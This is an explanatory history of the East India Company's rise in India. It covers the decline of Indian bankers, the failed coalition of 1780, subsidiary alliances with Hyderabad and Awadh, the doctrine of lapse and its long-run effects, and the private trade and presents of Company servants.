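The Company gradually learned to do without the largest houses. Banglapedia's *Banking System, Pre-modern* says that Bengal's bankers lost their hold on the currency and government finance once the Company controlled the revenue, and that most of the old houses declined as their income disappeared. In the meantime, the Company's tax collector at Murshidabad was still borrowing from several Indian bankers, including the Jagat Seths and the house of Gopal Das.

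In 1806 the British set up the Bank of Calcutta, which became the Bank of Bengal in 1809. In the Mercatus Center interview *Amol Agrawal on the Bankers who Built Modern India*, Agrawal compares it to the Bank of England because both were founded to finance wars. The bank gave the Company a lender in Calcutta that it could influence directly.

Officials' opinion of the bankers changed at about the same time. *Banias and the British* (Subramanian, 2008) contrasts officials' earlier view of the hundi network with their view by 1807, when the Bombay government wanted to curb the bankers and their "secret dealings". The Marathas were much weaker after the war of 1803–05, so Bombay could risk offending the bankers who had supplied its cash.

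Indian banking survived. Merchants went on using hundis for inland trade, and moneylenders still advanced cash to cultivators and artisans. Some families found a smaller role under British supervision. Khushalchand Jhaveri's sons lent to the Gaekwads, the Maratha rulers of Baroda, and, according to Sheth, guaranteed complicated agreements that British officials had negotiated. Families like theirs earned interest and received permanent grants of tax-free land, which later helped some of them move into modern industry. The Jhaveris' descendants now run the textile company Arvind Limited.

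## Why did Indian states not unite against the Company?

The Company beat a coalition at Buxar in 1764, and a larger one formed in 1780, when Mysore, the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad united against it. The alliance lasted about two years. Its members had separate quarrels with the Company, and Warren Hastings, the governor-general, broke up the league by settling with them one at a time. In 1790 the Marathas and the Nizam fought on the Company's side against Mysore.

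### The coalition of 1780

The Marathas' quarrel began with a disputed succession. In 1773 palace guards at Poona, the seat of the Maratha government, murdered the young Peshwa, and his uncle Raghunath Rao took the office. Ministers led by Nana Phadnavis drove him out and ruled for the murdered Peshwa's infant son. Raghunath Rao turned to the Company's government at Bombay, which promised to restore him in return for territory, including the island of Salsette. A Bombay army of about 4,000 men marched on Poona late in 1778. The Marathas surrounded it at Wadgaon in January 1779. Its commanders got away by promising to hand over Raghunath Rao and return everything Bombay had taken since 1773, but the Company then refused to honour the promise.

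James Grant Duff's *From 1779 to 1782*, a chapter of his 1826 history of the Marathas, describes the diplomacy that followed. Grant Duff was a Company officer with a low opinion of Maratha honesty, but he worked partly from Nana's letters. In 1779 Nana would not discuss peace until the Company surrendered Salsette and Raghunath Rao. Haidar Ali of Mysore was angry because the Company had captured Mahé, the French port through which he received weapons. The Nizam objected to the Madras government's treaty with his brother and rival, Basalat Jang, which gave the Company the district of Guntur and put Basalat Jang under British protection.

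The allies were said to be planning attacks on all three Presidencies. In return for joining, Haidar required the Poona ministers to recognise his right to the Maratha territory he had recently seized, as far north as the Krishna river, and to accept a tribute of only 11 lakh rupees a year for all his possessions. Nana signed away this land before entering the war, but he meant to recover it.

In July 1780 Haidar invaded the Carnatic with what Grant Duff calls the most formidable army the British had yet faced in India. On 10 September, at Pollilur, he destroyed a detachment of nearly 4,000 men under Colonel William Baillie. Hector Munro, who had won at Buxar, was a few miles away with the main Madras army and retreated to the coast. Dalrymple, quoted in History of War's *Anglo-Mysore Wars*, describes Pollilur as Haidar's most notable victory.

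Calcutta now had no money to spare for Bombay, which was fighting the Marathas. The Bombay government auctioned the copper in its warehouses, worth 10 or 12 lakhs, and sent troops to collect the Marathas' land revenue before the Marathas could. Its governor, William Hornby, remarked that soldiers tolerated late pay more easily on active service.

### How Hastings broke it up

The Nizam never began fighting. In February 1780, before Haidar's invasion, Hastings's government cancelled the Guntur treaty, which Madras had made without its approval. The British later spread a false report that the Mughal emperor had granted Haidar the whole Deccan, including the Nizam's country. According to Grant Duff, the Nizam believed it.

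Mudhoji Bhonsle, the Maratha ruler of Nagpur, sent 30,000 horsemen towards Bengal in October 1779 to satisfy his allies. They took seven months to get there, to signal privately to Hastings that they did not mean to attack. Hastings had secretly promised Mudhoji 16 lakhs of rupees and had paid three. Mudhoji's son, who commanded the army, at one point asked for 50. In 1781 he settled for the remaining 13, along with help in raising a loan of 10 lakhs and conquering a district that Nagpur had long wanted from the Peshwa. He also agreed to hire out 2,000 horsemen to the Company to fight Haidar. Grant Duff thought the policy objectionable but had little doubt that the Nagpur army could have plundered Bengal.

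Fighting had more effect on Mahadji Sindhia, the strongest Maratha commander in the north. In August 1780 a small Company force used ladders to climb into his fortress at Gwalior at night and took it without losing a man. The following March another force surprised his camp and captured thirteen guns. Sindhia concluded that he could lose his own lands while his rivals at Poona did nothing. In October 1781 he made a separate peace, recovered his territory west of the Jumna and offered to mediate.

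Nana held out longer. In March 1781 he told the British general, Thomas Goddard, that any proposal must include those "allied to, and connected with the councils of this state", by which he meant Haidar. A few weeks later, Maratha armies harassed Goddard's retreat from the hills near Poona and killed or wounded 466 of his men. But on 17 May 1782 Sindhia signed the Treaty of Salbai on the Peshwa's behalf. The Company gave back what it had conquered since 1776, kept Salsette and pensioned off Raghunath Rao. The treaty also committed the Maratha government to making Haidar give up his conquests from the British and the Nawab of Arcot, fourteen months after it had refused to make peace without him.

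Nana delayed ratifying the treaty for seven months. In his next chapter, *From 1773 to 1784*, Grant Duff explains that Nana told the British he was still Haidar's firm ally, hoping they would give up Salsette to win him over. He told Haidar's envoys that he would join the British unless Haidar returned the land south of the Krishna. Meanwhile, he was planning to join the Nizam in attacking Haidar. Haidar died on 7 December 1782, and the Peshwa's government ratified the treaty thirteen days later.

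The coalition had also missed its best chance to hurt the Company. Sindhia had proposed invading Bengal, whose taxes paid for the British armies elsewhere, and wanted the other great Maratha commander, Tukoji Holkar, to join him. Nana refused to send Holkar. He feared that Goddard would stay in the west and that Sindhia and Holkar might end their quarrel, which Nana had been encouraging for his own safety. By the time Haidar offered to pay for the invasion, Hastings had let Sindhia know that the Company would not interfere with his ambitions at Delhi.

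### Fighting beside the Company

Haidar's son, Tipu Sultan, made his own peace with the Company in March 1784. That June, Nana and the Nizam met near the Krishna to plan an attack on him. Gandhi's *Modern South India* reports that the French commander Bussy was then wondering whether France could "unite the three Indian powers" against the English. But Grant Duff's *A History of the Mahrattas* records that Nana asked the British for an alliance against Tipu. They were less keen than he had hoped, so he went to war beside the Nizam and Mudhoji Bhonsle instead. The fighting ended in 1787 and settled very little.

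In December 1789 Tipu attacked Travancore, a state under the Company's protection. Lord Cornwallis, now governor-general, signed treaties with the Peshwa and the Nizam in the summer of 1790, promising each an equal share of any conquests. The Marathas' help mattered a great deal. In May 1791 Cornwallis got close to Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, but had to destroy his siege guns and retreat because his army was starving. He then met two Maratha armies with plenty of food to sell. The allies returned in 1792, and Tipu gave up about half his territory, paid a large indemnity and handed over two of his sons as hostages.

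Cartwright's *Anglo-Mysore Wars* (2022) credits a triple alliance of the Company, the Marathas and the Nizam with finally subduing Mysore. That describes 1792 well, but the Marathas took almost no part in the last war, in 1799, when troops of the Company and the Nizam stormed Seringapatam and killed Tipu.

The Marathas were the only power left that could match the Company, but they were fighting each other. Sindhia's troops had killed one of Jaswant Rao Holkar's brothers, and the new Peshwa, Baji Rao II, had ordered the execution of another. In October 1802 Holkar beat the combined armies of Sindhia and the Peshwa outside Poona. Baji Rao fled to the British and signed a treaty accepting their protection. Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur went to war with the Company over the treaty in 1803, but Holkar stood aside while the Company defeated them both. By the time he fought the Company in 1804,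 they had already made peace with it.

In the last war, of 1817–18, the Peshwa, Nagpur and Holkar's government all fought the Company within a few weeks, but in separate places and without a common plan. Sindhia signed a treaty with the British on the day the Peshwa's army attacked. The Company abolished the office of Peshwa and took most of his land. Thompson argues in *The Making of the Indian Princes* that the British won control of India in the twenty years between Tipu's death and the Peshwa's removal.

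### Nearer enemies and family quarrels

The simplest explanation is that these rulers, like the Company's sepoys, did not think of themselves as Indians defending India. Even Tipu fought to preserve his own power, according to *History of Tipu Sultan* (Hasan, 1971). The lack of national feeling explains why a ruler felt no shame in hiring British troops against a neighbour, but not why rulers failed to combine out of self-interest, as European states with no common nationality had done against Louis XIV. The coalition of 1780 also formed without any national feeling.

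Local rivalries explain more of the failure to unite. *The Native States of India*, by the colonial official William Lee-Warner, describes how the Peshwa, the Nizam and Haidar each wanted the other two weakened. If the Nizam defeated Haidar, the Peshwa could hardly expect a stronger Nizam to keep paying him tribute. The Nizam, who had already suffered at Maratha hands, also feared a stronger Peshwa. A victory over the Company would not have removed these fears, and might have made them worse by strengthening whichever ally gained most. The land between the Krishna and Mysore was a particular difficulty, because the Peshwa's government could recover it only from Haidar or Tipu.

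Disputed successions made matters worse by giving the Company a candidate to support. Raghunath Rao brought it into Maratha politics in the 1770s, and his son did so again in 1802. Basalat Jang nearly gave it a foothold in the Nizam's family. A ruler whose succession was disputed had reason to fear a British-backed relative more than the British, and a claimant with no army had little to lose by asking the Company for one. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* lists the rivalry between the Holkars and the Sindhias among the traditional explanations for the Company's success. Holkar's neutrality in 1803 supports this explanation, although the Maratha alliance it weakened had already lost the Peshwa.

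### Did Indian rulers see it coming?

Several of these rulers understood the danger, though historians have often called them short-sighted. Hasan writes that Tipu was more aware of British designs than any other Indian prince, warned the Nizam and the Marathas about them, and tried to form a confederacy to prevent British rule. Sindhia had chosen Bengal as the place to attack. In letters to Nagpur in 1781, Nana threatened Mudhoji with "the utmost vengeance" (Grant Duff's words) for deserting the coalition, so he clearly knew that separate deals would harm it.

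But they had good reasons to doubt each other's warnings. Tipu was asking for help from two governments whose land he held. By Grant Duff's account, he had also claimed sovereignty over Bijapur in 1784 and told the Nizam to adopt Mysore's weights and measures. Nana had spoken for the coalition in 1781, but a year later he was planning to attack one of its members. Anyone who joined a new league against the Company had to consider what his partners would do once the British were gone.

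### Was the Company a more reliable ally?

The economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy base their explanation on this problem of trust. In *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), they point out that the Company's military strength was also a risk to it, since it could have frightened Indian states into combining. They argue that this did not happen because the Company's promises to Indian rulers were more credible than those rulers' promises to each other. The more cautious 2010 version of the paper accepts the usual explanations, British strength and Indian distrust, as correct but incomplete, and describes the Company's credibility as imperfect but essential.

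Before the mid-1780s the Company had a poor record of keeping treaties. It signed a treaty of mutual defence with Haidar in 1769, then gave him no help when the Marathas invaded. It also disowned the agreement made at Wadgaon. One Presidency could cancel a treaty that another had made, as happened over Guntur. The Company's leaders at Madras knew this was a problem, and in September 1781 they wrote to offer the Peshwa a treaty "which no servant of the Company should have power to break".

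Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior*, studied the negotiations before the war of 1790 and concluded that the Company's allies were not short-sighted. They based this on Pitt's India Act of 1784, in which Parliament barred the governor-general from attacking an Indian state without orders from London, unless that state had attacked or was preparing to attack the Company or an ally it was bound to defend. The Act also gave Calcutta firmer control over Madras and Bombay. An Indian ruler could therefore help the Company against Tipu with less fear that it would attack him next, and with more confidence that he would receive his share of the land.

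A small example shows how far-sighted rulers could still end up worse off. The numbers are invented. Suppose that Poona and Hyderabad each have a revenue of 100 and must decide whether to join the Company against Mysore:

- If both refuse, the Company cannot win, and each keeps 100.
- If only one joins, it gains land worth 40 from Mysore and later loses 20 to a stronger Company, which leaves 120. The one that refused is now isolated and loses 60, which leaves 40.
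- If both join, they gain 20 each, but the Company becomes so strong that each later loses 50, which leaves 70.

| | Hyderabad refuses | Hyderabad joins |
|---|---|---|
| Poona refuses | Poona 100, Hyderabad 100 | Poona 40, Hyderabad 120 |
| Poona joins | Poona 120, Hyderabad 40 | Poona 70, Hyderabad 70 |

Nana does better by joining whether he expects the Nizam to refuse (120 against 100) or to join (70 against 40). The Nizam reasons the same way, so both join and get 70 each, although each would have had 100 if both had refused. Mysore also loses. The figures already include the later losses, so neither ruler has overlooked them.

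Now suppose that neither ruler trusts the Company, and each sees a three-in-four chance that it will keep the promised land for itself. Joining alone is then worth 90 on average, which is less than the 100 from a joint refusal. Joining together is worth 55, which is still better than being the only one to refuse. A united front is now possible, but only if each ruler is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will refuse too. The Company's reliability and the Indian states' distrust of each other therefore both made a united front less likely. Rulers who trusted the Company had a reason to join it whatever their neighbours did, and even rulers who distrusted it needed to trust their neighbours before they would refuse.

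Oak and Swamy make a good case that the allies of 1790 knew what they were doing, but the Act probably mattered less than their argument suggests. Nana and the Nizam had fought Tipu in 1785–87 without British help, to recover land he held, so they needed little persuading. In October 1783, before the Act, Sindhia had signed a treaty with the British to put pressure on Tipu. Hastings had also detached most of the coalition of 1780, when the Company's promises were much less credible. Nor can the Act explain the wars after 1798, when Richard Wellesley found enough provocation to fight both Mysore and the Marathas.

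The Company was also less useful as a protector when it avoided wars. In 1795 the Marathas attacked the Nizam, who had fought beside the British three years earlier and hoped they would defend him. The governor-general, Sir John Shore, stayed neutral, partly because he thought the Act and the existing treaties gave him no right to intervene. The Nizam lost at Kharda and had to surrender territory and money. He later accepted much closer British protection, and in return he gave the Company, in 1800, all the land he had gained from Mysore.

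## How did treaties of protection turn states into dependencies?

Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler paid for Company troops to defend him and gave up the right to deal freely with other states. He did not command the troops, and the treaty usually stopped him from hiring anyone who could replace them, so he had no other source of protection when the Company raised its price. Awadh had lost about half its land this way by 1801, and it lost the rest in 1856. Hyderabad signed in 1798 but still existed as a state when British rule in India ended.

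### What the Nizam signed

On 1 September 1798, the Company and the Nizam of Hyderabad made a treaty that increased the Company's force in his country to 6,000 sepoys, with cannon and European gunners, and made it permanent. Under the treaty, which the Rare Book Society of India reproduces, the troops were to protect the Nizam and his heirs and put down rebels, but not to collect his taxes or be sent out on "trifling occasions".

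For this the Nizam owed about 24 lakhs of rupees a year, in silver, in four equal instalments. That was 403 rupees for each sepoy, more than five times a sepoy's basic pay in the 1750s, because the price also covered guns, artillerymen and equipment. If he paid late, the Company could withhold part of the tribute it owed him for the Northern Circars, a strip of coast north of Madras. He also had to assign the Company the revenue of certain districts, enough to cover the whole yearly subsidy, so the treaty set out in advance how a debt would become a claim on land.

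According to Briggs's 1861 history *The Nizam*, the Company itself was far behind in 1784 with the tribute it owed the Nizam for the Circars, and hoped to clear the debt within two years if peace lasted. The Nizam offered to cancel the arrears and also pay a crore (10 million) of rupees if the Company returned the territory. The resident at his court, Mr Johnson, recommended the offer. The directors censured Johnson for raising the Nizam's hopes and ordered his removal.

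The other clauses of the 1798 treaty cut the Nizam off from anyone else who might have helped him. He had to dismiss his French officers, disband the troops they commanded, and employ no other Europeans without the Company's consent. Neither side could write to the Peshwa's government about important business without telling the other. If the Nizam quarrelled with the Peshwa, he had to accept the Company's settlement. A second treaty, in October 1800, forbade him to attack anyone and required him to consult the Company before negotiating with any other power.

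### Why rulers agreed

In return, the Nizam gained protection he had lacked in 1795, when the Marathas beat him while the Company stood aside. In the treaty of 1800, the Company promised to defend his territory as it defended its own. It also promised him troops against his own subjects, and the treaty named the landholders of Shorapur and Gadwal, who might refuse to pay him what they owed.

A ruler with several Company battalions near his palace also had less to fear from his generals and relatives. A claimant might have to accept the alliance in return for the throne. The Peshwa Baji Rao II signed his treaty in 1802, after Holkar had driven him out of Poona.

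Thomas Munro, a Company officer who later governed Madras, thought this protection did harm. In 1817 he told the governor-general that bad rulers in India had usually faced a palace coup, a rebellion or an invasion, and that a British force removed all three dangers. Munro's argument helps explain why a protected state might be badly governed even if its ruler was no worse than his predecessors.

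### How a subsidy became a debt

Land tax revenue rose and fell with the harvest, while the subsidy owed to the Company stayed the same. In an invented example, a ruler collects 100 in an ordinary year and 80 in a bad one, spends 65 on his own government and army, and owes the Company 30. He saves 5 in an ordinary year and falls 15 short in a bad one, so a single bad harvest uses up three years of savings. If he settles a debt of 15 by giving up a district that yields 10, his ordinary revenue drops to 90. He still needs 95, so he now falls 5 short even in an ordinary year.

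A ruler can keep up with the subsidy by spending less on his own troops, but then he depends more on the Company's and may find it harder to collect taxes. He can also give the Company enough land to end the subsidy altogether, as the Nizam did in 1800 with the territory he had gained from Mysore. The treaty called this transfer a "final close" of accounts and barred the Company from asking for more if the land yielded less than expected.

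Awadh's nawabs went on paying in cash for much longer:

| Year | What Awadh paid or gave up |
|---|---|
| 1773 | 50 lakhs for the districts of Kora and Allahabad, and 2.1 lakhs a month for a Company brigade whenever the nawab used it |
| 1775 | Benares, with a revenue of about 22 lakhs a year, and a higher charge of 2.6 lakhs a month |
| 1787 | A subsidy of 50 lakhs a year |
| 1797 | Up to 5.5 lakhs a year more, for cavalry |
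| 1798 | A subsidy of 76 lakhs a year, and the fort of Allahabad |
| 1801 | Districts with a stated revenue of about 135 lakhs a year |
| 1856 | The rest of the country |

When the Nawab Shuja ud-Daula died in 1775, the Calcutta council held that his treaties had lapsed and made his son, Asaf ud-Daula, accept worse terms. These raised the charge to about 31 lakhs a year, but the Company kept adding troops and other expenses. When Cornwallis reviewed the account in 1787, he found that the nawab had been paying about 84 lakhs. Cornwallis's figure of 50 lakhs was therefore a real concession, though still well above what the 1775 treaty required.

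Basu (1943), in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, describes Awadh as a source of income for the Company when its own finances were poor. He also describes Awadh's ruler, Asaf ud-Daula, as bad with money, keeping 1,200 elephants and 3,000 saddle horses that he never rode and buying trinkets from European adventurers at absurd prices. Basu concludes that Awadh's fate was inevitable under a despotic government in which the people had no share.

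By 1801 the nawab of Awadh was Asaf ud-Daula's half-brother Saadat Ali, who was careful with money. Richard Wellesley, the governor-general, cited the danger of an Afghan invasion and told him to disband much of his army and pay for more Company troops, which would cost about 50 lakh rupees a year. When Saadat Ali worried aloud about finding the money, Wellesley used this as a reason to demand land as security. The nawab replied that he had paid punctually and asked why the Company needed any territory.

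According to an essay on Wellesley transcribed on FromThePage, an ultimatum in January 1801 required Saadat Ali either to accept a treaty like that of Tanjore, whose ruler had handed his government to the Company, or to give up Rohilkhand and the Doab, the land between the Ganges and the Jumna. He gave up the land on 10 November. Its stated revenue roughly equalled the old subsidy plus the cost of the new troops. Arrears had weakened Awadh under Asaf ud-Daula, but Saadat Ali was paying on time when the Company took half the country in 1801.

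### Residents, ministers and heirs

A resident began as a diplomat and observer. Briggs quotes Cornwallis as saying he left John Kennaway at Hyderabad in the late 1780s to "keep a watchful eye" on the Nizam and build confidence between the two governments. Once a ruler could not deal freely with anyone else, the resident had far more influence over him. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* (Fisher, 1984) describes a system in which a single official controlled a state through "advice" to its ruler.

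The ruler could refuse the resident's advice, but he depended on the resident for access to the troops that protected him. A minister with the resident's support could therefore stay in office without the ruler's, and a prince who wanted the throne needed the Company to recognise him.

Awadh went through all of this within about a year. Early in 1797 the governor-general, Sir John Shore, secured the dismissal of Asaf ud-Daula's favourite minister, Jhao Lal. The nawab died that September, and people said he had refused all medicine out of despair. Calcutta accepted his son Wazir Ali as nawab. Shore then ordered an inquiry into whether Wazir Ali was Asaf ud-Daula's son and decided that he was, but changed his mind after travelling to Lucknow. He deposed Wazir Ali in January 1798 and installed Saadat Ali. On 21 February Saadat Ali signed the treaty raising the subsidy to 76 lakhs. Whatever Shore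 believed about Wazir Ali's birth, the Company gained a nawab who owed it his throne and could hardly refuse its terms.

In its 1800 treaty with Hyderabad, the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam's relations, subjects or servants. When his chief minister died in 1808, the Company let him choose a successor only on condition that the new minister left business to Chandu Lal, whom the British preferred. According to *Empire of Influence*, an Asian Review of Books review of Callie Wilkinson's 2023 book on the residents, the Nizam refused an invitation to a party at the residency that year because he had heard that the Company meant to replace him with his brother.

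Wilkinson's thesis, *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, found that residents were often less powerful than this suggests. In 1816 the Nawab of Awadh asked the governor-general for a dead relative's property at Faizabad. The governor-general refused, but the nawab celebrated in public as if the request had been granted, and the baffled resident found that everyone believed him. The thesis also stresses that residents relied on Indian secretaries and courtiers with interests of their own. Residents could often block a ruler's plans, but they needed the country's officials to govern it.

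### Awadh in 1856 and Hyderabad's escape

After 1801 Awadh owed no subsidy and became one of the Company's lenders. A British Library record describes how the Company repaid the nawab's loan of one crore (ten million) rupees with land it had conquered from Nepal. Debt therefore cannot explain why the Company annexed Awadh in 1856.

The Company relied instead on another part of the treaty of 1801, which required the nawab to set up a government "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects" and to follow British advice. Officials complained for decades that his successors had not done so. William Sleeman, the resident, toured the country in 1849–50 and reported serious disorder, though he opposed outright annexation. In February 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, demanded that Wajid Ali Shah, by then called King of Awadh, sign over his government. When the king refused, the Company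 took over the government.

Hyderabad had better terms than Awadh. The land it gave up in 1800 was recently conquered, whereas Awadh lost half its established territory. The Nizam had also made no general promise to govern well. But he too fell into debt again. The Company got him to maintain a second force under British officers, the Hyderabad Contingent, and in 1853 Dalhousie took over the cotton-growing province of Berar to cover its cost.

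The Nizam was also lucky. In a private letter of 1848, Dalhousie wrote that he had "two other kingdoms on hand to dispose of", Awadh and Hyderabad. The Crown gave up annexation in 1858, when the Nizam still ruled Hyderabad.

### The doctrine of lapse

A Hindu ruler without a son could adopt one, who inherited his property and performed his funeral rites. Dalhousie accepted that an adopted son could inherit private property, but held that he could take the throne of a dependent state only with the Company's consent, which Dalhousie would normally refuse. The state would then "lapse" to the Company.

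Earlier governors-general had seldom used this power. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, counts fifteen rulers who died without a natural heir between 1836 and 1847, and only one of their states was annexed for that reason. Under Dalhousie, from 1848 to 1856, eight such rulers died and the Company kept four of their states:

- Satara was a small Maratha kingdom that the Company had set up in 1818. Its raja adopted a son on his deathbed in 1848. Dalhousie argued that the Company could take back what it had created.
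- Sambalpur, in eastern India, followed when its ruler died in 1849.
- The ruler of Jhansi adopted a boy the day before he died in November 1853. His widow, Lakshmibai, appealed on the child's behalf and lost.
- The Raja of Nagpur died in December 1853 without adopting anyone. Nagpur was much the largest of the four.

Dalhousie wanted to annex the other four states as well. The directors stopped him from annexing Karauli, his successor returned Ajaigarh, and the heirs chosen by the rulers of Orchha and Chhatarpur succeeded them.

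Indirect rule was cheap. Fisher traced only 615 British officials who held political posts between the 1760s and 1857, and he believes this was nearly all of them. But annexation gave the Company a state's whole land tax instead of a fixed subsidy. In his minute on Satara, Dalhousie also wanted to be rid of small states that lay between British provinces and hindered troop movements. He and many of his colleagues sincerely believed that the people would be better off under British officials.

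Revenue seems to have mattered over the longer run. In Iyer's figures, districts under direct rule had about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,080 in the states that kept their rulers, and less than half the proportion of barren land. The financial case for Dalhousie's annexations was weaker, because he took whichever states happened to lose their rulers, and each new province needed a garrison and a full set of officials.

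### Direct and indirect rule compared

The British tended to choose good land for direct rule, which makes it hard to tell how that rule affected the people under it. In a simple comparison of modern Indian districts, those the British had governed directly had more irrigation than the others, and their crop yields were more than 20 per cent higher, but they may have been better farmland to begin with.

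Iyer used the doctrine of lapse as a natural experiment. A ruler's death without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 had little to do with his state's soil or prospects, but it greatly raised the chance of annexation. She studied only districts that were still under Indian rulers in 1848 and used these deaths to estimate the effect of direct rule.

The farming advantage disappeared, and in the censuses of 1981 and 1991, villages in directly ruled districts were less likely to have middle schools, health centres or roads. These districts also had higher poverty and infant mortality. As a check, Iyer looked at states whose rulers died without heirs after 1858, when the British no longer annexed states for that reason, and found no significant difference between these and other states in overall access to public services.

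The result depends on very few cases, since only four states, covering sixteen modern districts, lapsed permanently. When Iyer randomly reassigned which rulers died without an heir, a gap in overall services as large as the real one appeared about 5 per cent of the time, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

The Indian states taxed their people more heavily than the British did, so lower taxes do not explain the difference. Iyer thinks that rulers governed better because the British could depose them. Between 1858 and 1947, the British did so in 21 of the 71 states she studied. Districts where they had deposed a ruler did no better than those under direct rule. If she is right, the benefit came largely from the Crown's system after 1858, when a bad ruler might lose his throne but his family would normally keep the state, so it is not good evidence that the Company's alliances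 had worked well.

*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) repeats the study with later censuses. The table gives the estimated effect of direct rule on the share of villages with each service, in percentage points.

| Service | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| Primary health subcentre | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

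Iyer and Weir say the gaps had closed by 2001 and credit government programmes aimed at villages that lacked these services. None of the differences for 2001 is statistically significant, but the estimates for schools and roads were still sizeable that year and came close to zero only in 2011. Other researchers have found more private investment and less land inequality in the districts the British ruled directly.

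## How did the Company's employees profit from conquest?

The Company's employees profited from conquest by trading tax-free, taking presents from the rulers they installed, supplying the army and sharing its plunder, and lending to Indian princes at high interest. Little of this money reached the Company, which sometimes had to pay for wars that its employees' dealings had helped to start.

### Low pay and private trade

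The Company paid tiny salaries because it expected its employees to live by private trade. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* attributes the poor pay mainly to a desire to save money. The Company kept the trade between Asia and Europe for itself, but by 1680 it had given up the "country trade" between Asian ports. An employee could therefore send Bengal cloth to the Persian Gulf without competing with the Company.

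Private trade also gave the directors some hold over people they could not watch. Economists call this difficulty a principal-agent problem. The agent in Calcutta knew far more about what he was doing than the principal in London, who heard about it half a year later. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and the bonds servants posted before they were hired did little. A dismissed servant could no longer use the Company's resources for his own trade, which was usually worth much more than his salary. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, add that the freedom to trade privately helped to keep out less able recruits, who could expect to earn less from it.

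An invented example shows how the threat of dismissal worked. A servant earns £20 a year in salary and £500 from trade, and expects to stay ten more years, so dismissal would cost him £5,200. If he has a one-in-four chance of being caught, cheating the Company costs him £1,300 on average, which is more than the £1,000 he might gain. If he had only his salary to lose, the average cost would be £50. But if a new nawab offers him £20,000, he can take it, lose his job and still be far better off. Hejeebu's explanation therefore fits the Company as a trader better than the Company after 1757, when a single present could be worth more than a whole career.

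### What the ships' captains did

Erikson and Bearman (2006) found in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* that private trade at sea also widened the Company's commercial network. They mapped the links between ports using records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains had cargo space for their own goods, and many stayed in Asia to trade when they should have been sailing home.

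No captain recorded private trade in the Company's books, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They left out ships that only went back and forth between two ports, since the Company sometimes hired ships out for such trips. Between 1680 and 1764, 288 of 1,070 voyages qualified. Captains who already knew four or more of the regions on their route made such voyages 66 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for captains who knew none.

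When Erikson and Bearman removed these voyages from the maps for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network split in two. Removing the same number of other voyages with matching destinations did less damage, as did removing voyages at random in 100 simulations for each period. Private traders were twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. The Dutch company, which tried to control the country trade from its headquarters at Batavia, was slower to enter new markets and did not trade directly with China.

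Some of this result comes from the way Erikson and Bearman chose the voyages. A ship that stays longer and doubles back usually calls at more ports, so leaving it out removes more links than leaving out a ship that goes straight to the same destination and home. However, the evidence that experienced captains made these voyages suggests that they were trading and not just delayed.

The directors had not planned any of this. They kept urging captains to hurry, because the Company leased its ships and paid the owners for delays, which may have cost it up to 36 per cent of profits in some seasons. In 1753 Captain Henry Kent of the *Dragon* spent about three months in Madagascar exchanging guns and alcohol for slaves, although the Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. He missed his sailing season, which delayed the Company by another year.

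Servants ashore mostly traded along existing routes, according to Erikson and Bearman, but they had more to do with the coming of British rule.

### The passes and the break with Mir Qasim

After 1757 the Company's employees in Bengal moved into the inland trade in salt, betel nut, rice and other everyday goods. They avoided duties by using the Company's passes, or dastaks, which legally covered only the Company's own imports and exports. Indian merchants paid duty at one toll house after another, so an employee with a pass could undersell them and still make a large profit.

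The servants' Indian agents, called gomastas, also forced people to buy from them above the market price and sell to them below it. If a toll collector stopped their goods, sepoys might carry him off to the nearest trading post. In March 1762 Mir Qasim complained that every man with a pass "regards himself as not less than the Company". Warren Hastings, then a junior member of the Calcutta council, travelled upriver that spring and saw English flags on nearly every boat. Villagers had shut their shops and fled because they feared his party would rob them.

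Late that year Hastings and the governor, Henry Vansittart, met Mir Qasim at Monghyr and agreed a compromise. Company servants could trade inland if they paid 9 per cent on the purchase price, far less than Indian merchants paid. Vansittart thought this generous to his colleagues, since they had no right to the trade. But on 1 March 1763 the council rejected the agreement, with only Vansittart and Hastings dissenting. It offered to pay 2.5 per cent on salt and nothing on other goods. It also made the heads of British factories, many of whom were inland traders themselves, the judges of disputes with the nawab's subjects.

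Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everyone. He lost revenue, but his own merchants could now compete on equal terms. The council called this a hostile act and demanded that he tax his merchants again.

Some councillors also feared the European-style army that Mir Qasim was building, so trade was not the only cause of the war that began that summer. But their commercial aims are clear from their terms for restoring Mir Jafar. He had to exempt Company servants from every duty except the 2.5 per cent on salt and put the old duties back on everyone else. He also promised to compensate individuals for their losses, which the councillors first told him would come to about 10 lakhs of rupees. The claim grew to 53 lakhs, and one of the Company's directors said that seven-eighths of it was for losses in the illegal inland trade. Meanwhile the Company was so short of money that it borrowed from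 its own servants at 8 per cent and sent ships home half empty.

### Presents from new nawabs

Between 1757 and 1765 Bengal had four changes of nawab, and the Company's servants and soldiers received presents after each one. The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* (1773) lists the acceptance of presents among the subjects of its inquiry, and the committee later added up the sums that witnesses had proved or admitted:

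| Years | Occasion | Presents (£) |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | Mir Jafar replaces Siraj ud-Daula | 1,239,000 |
| 1760 | Mir Qasim replaces Mir Jafar | 200,000 |
| 1763–64 | Mir Jafar returns, and the war continues | 500,000 |
| 1765–66 | Najm ud-Daula succeeds, and later gifts | 230,000 |
| Total | | 2,169,000 |

These figures include gifts to the army and navy, but not the treaty payments to the Company itself or the compensation for private losses. They are probably too low, because the committee could count only what people disclosed.

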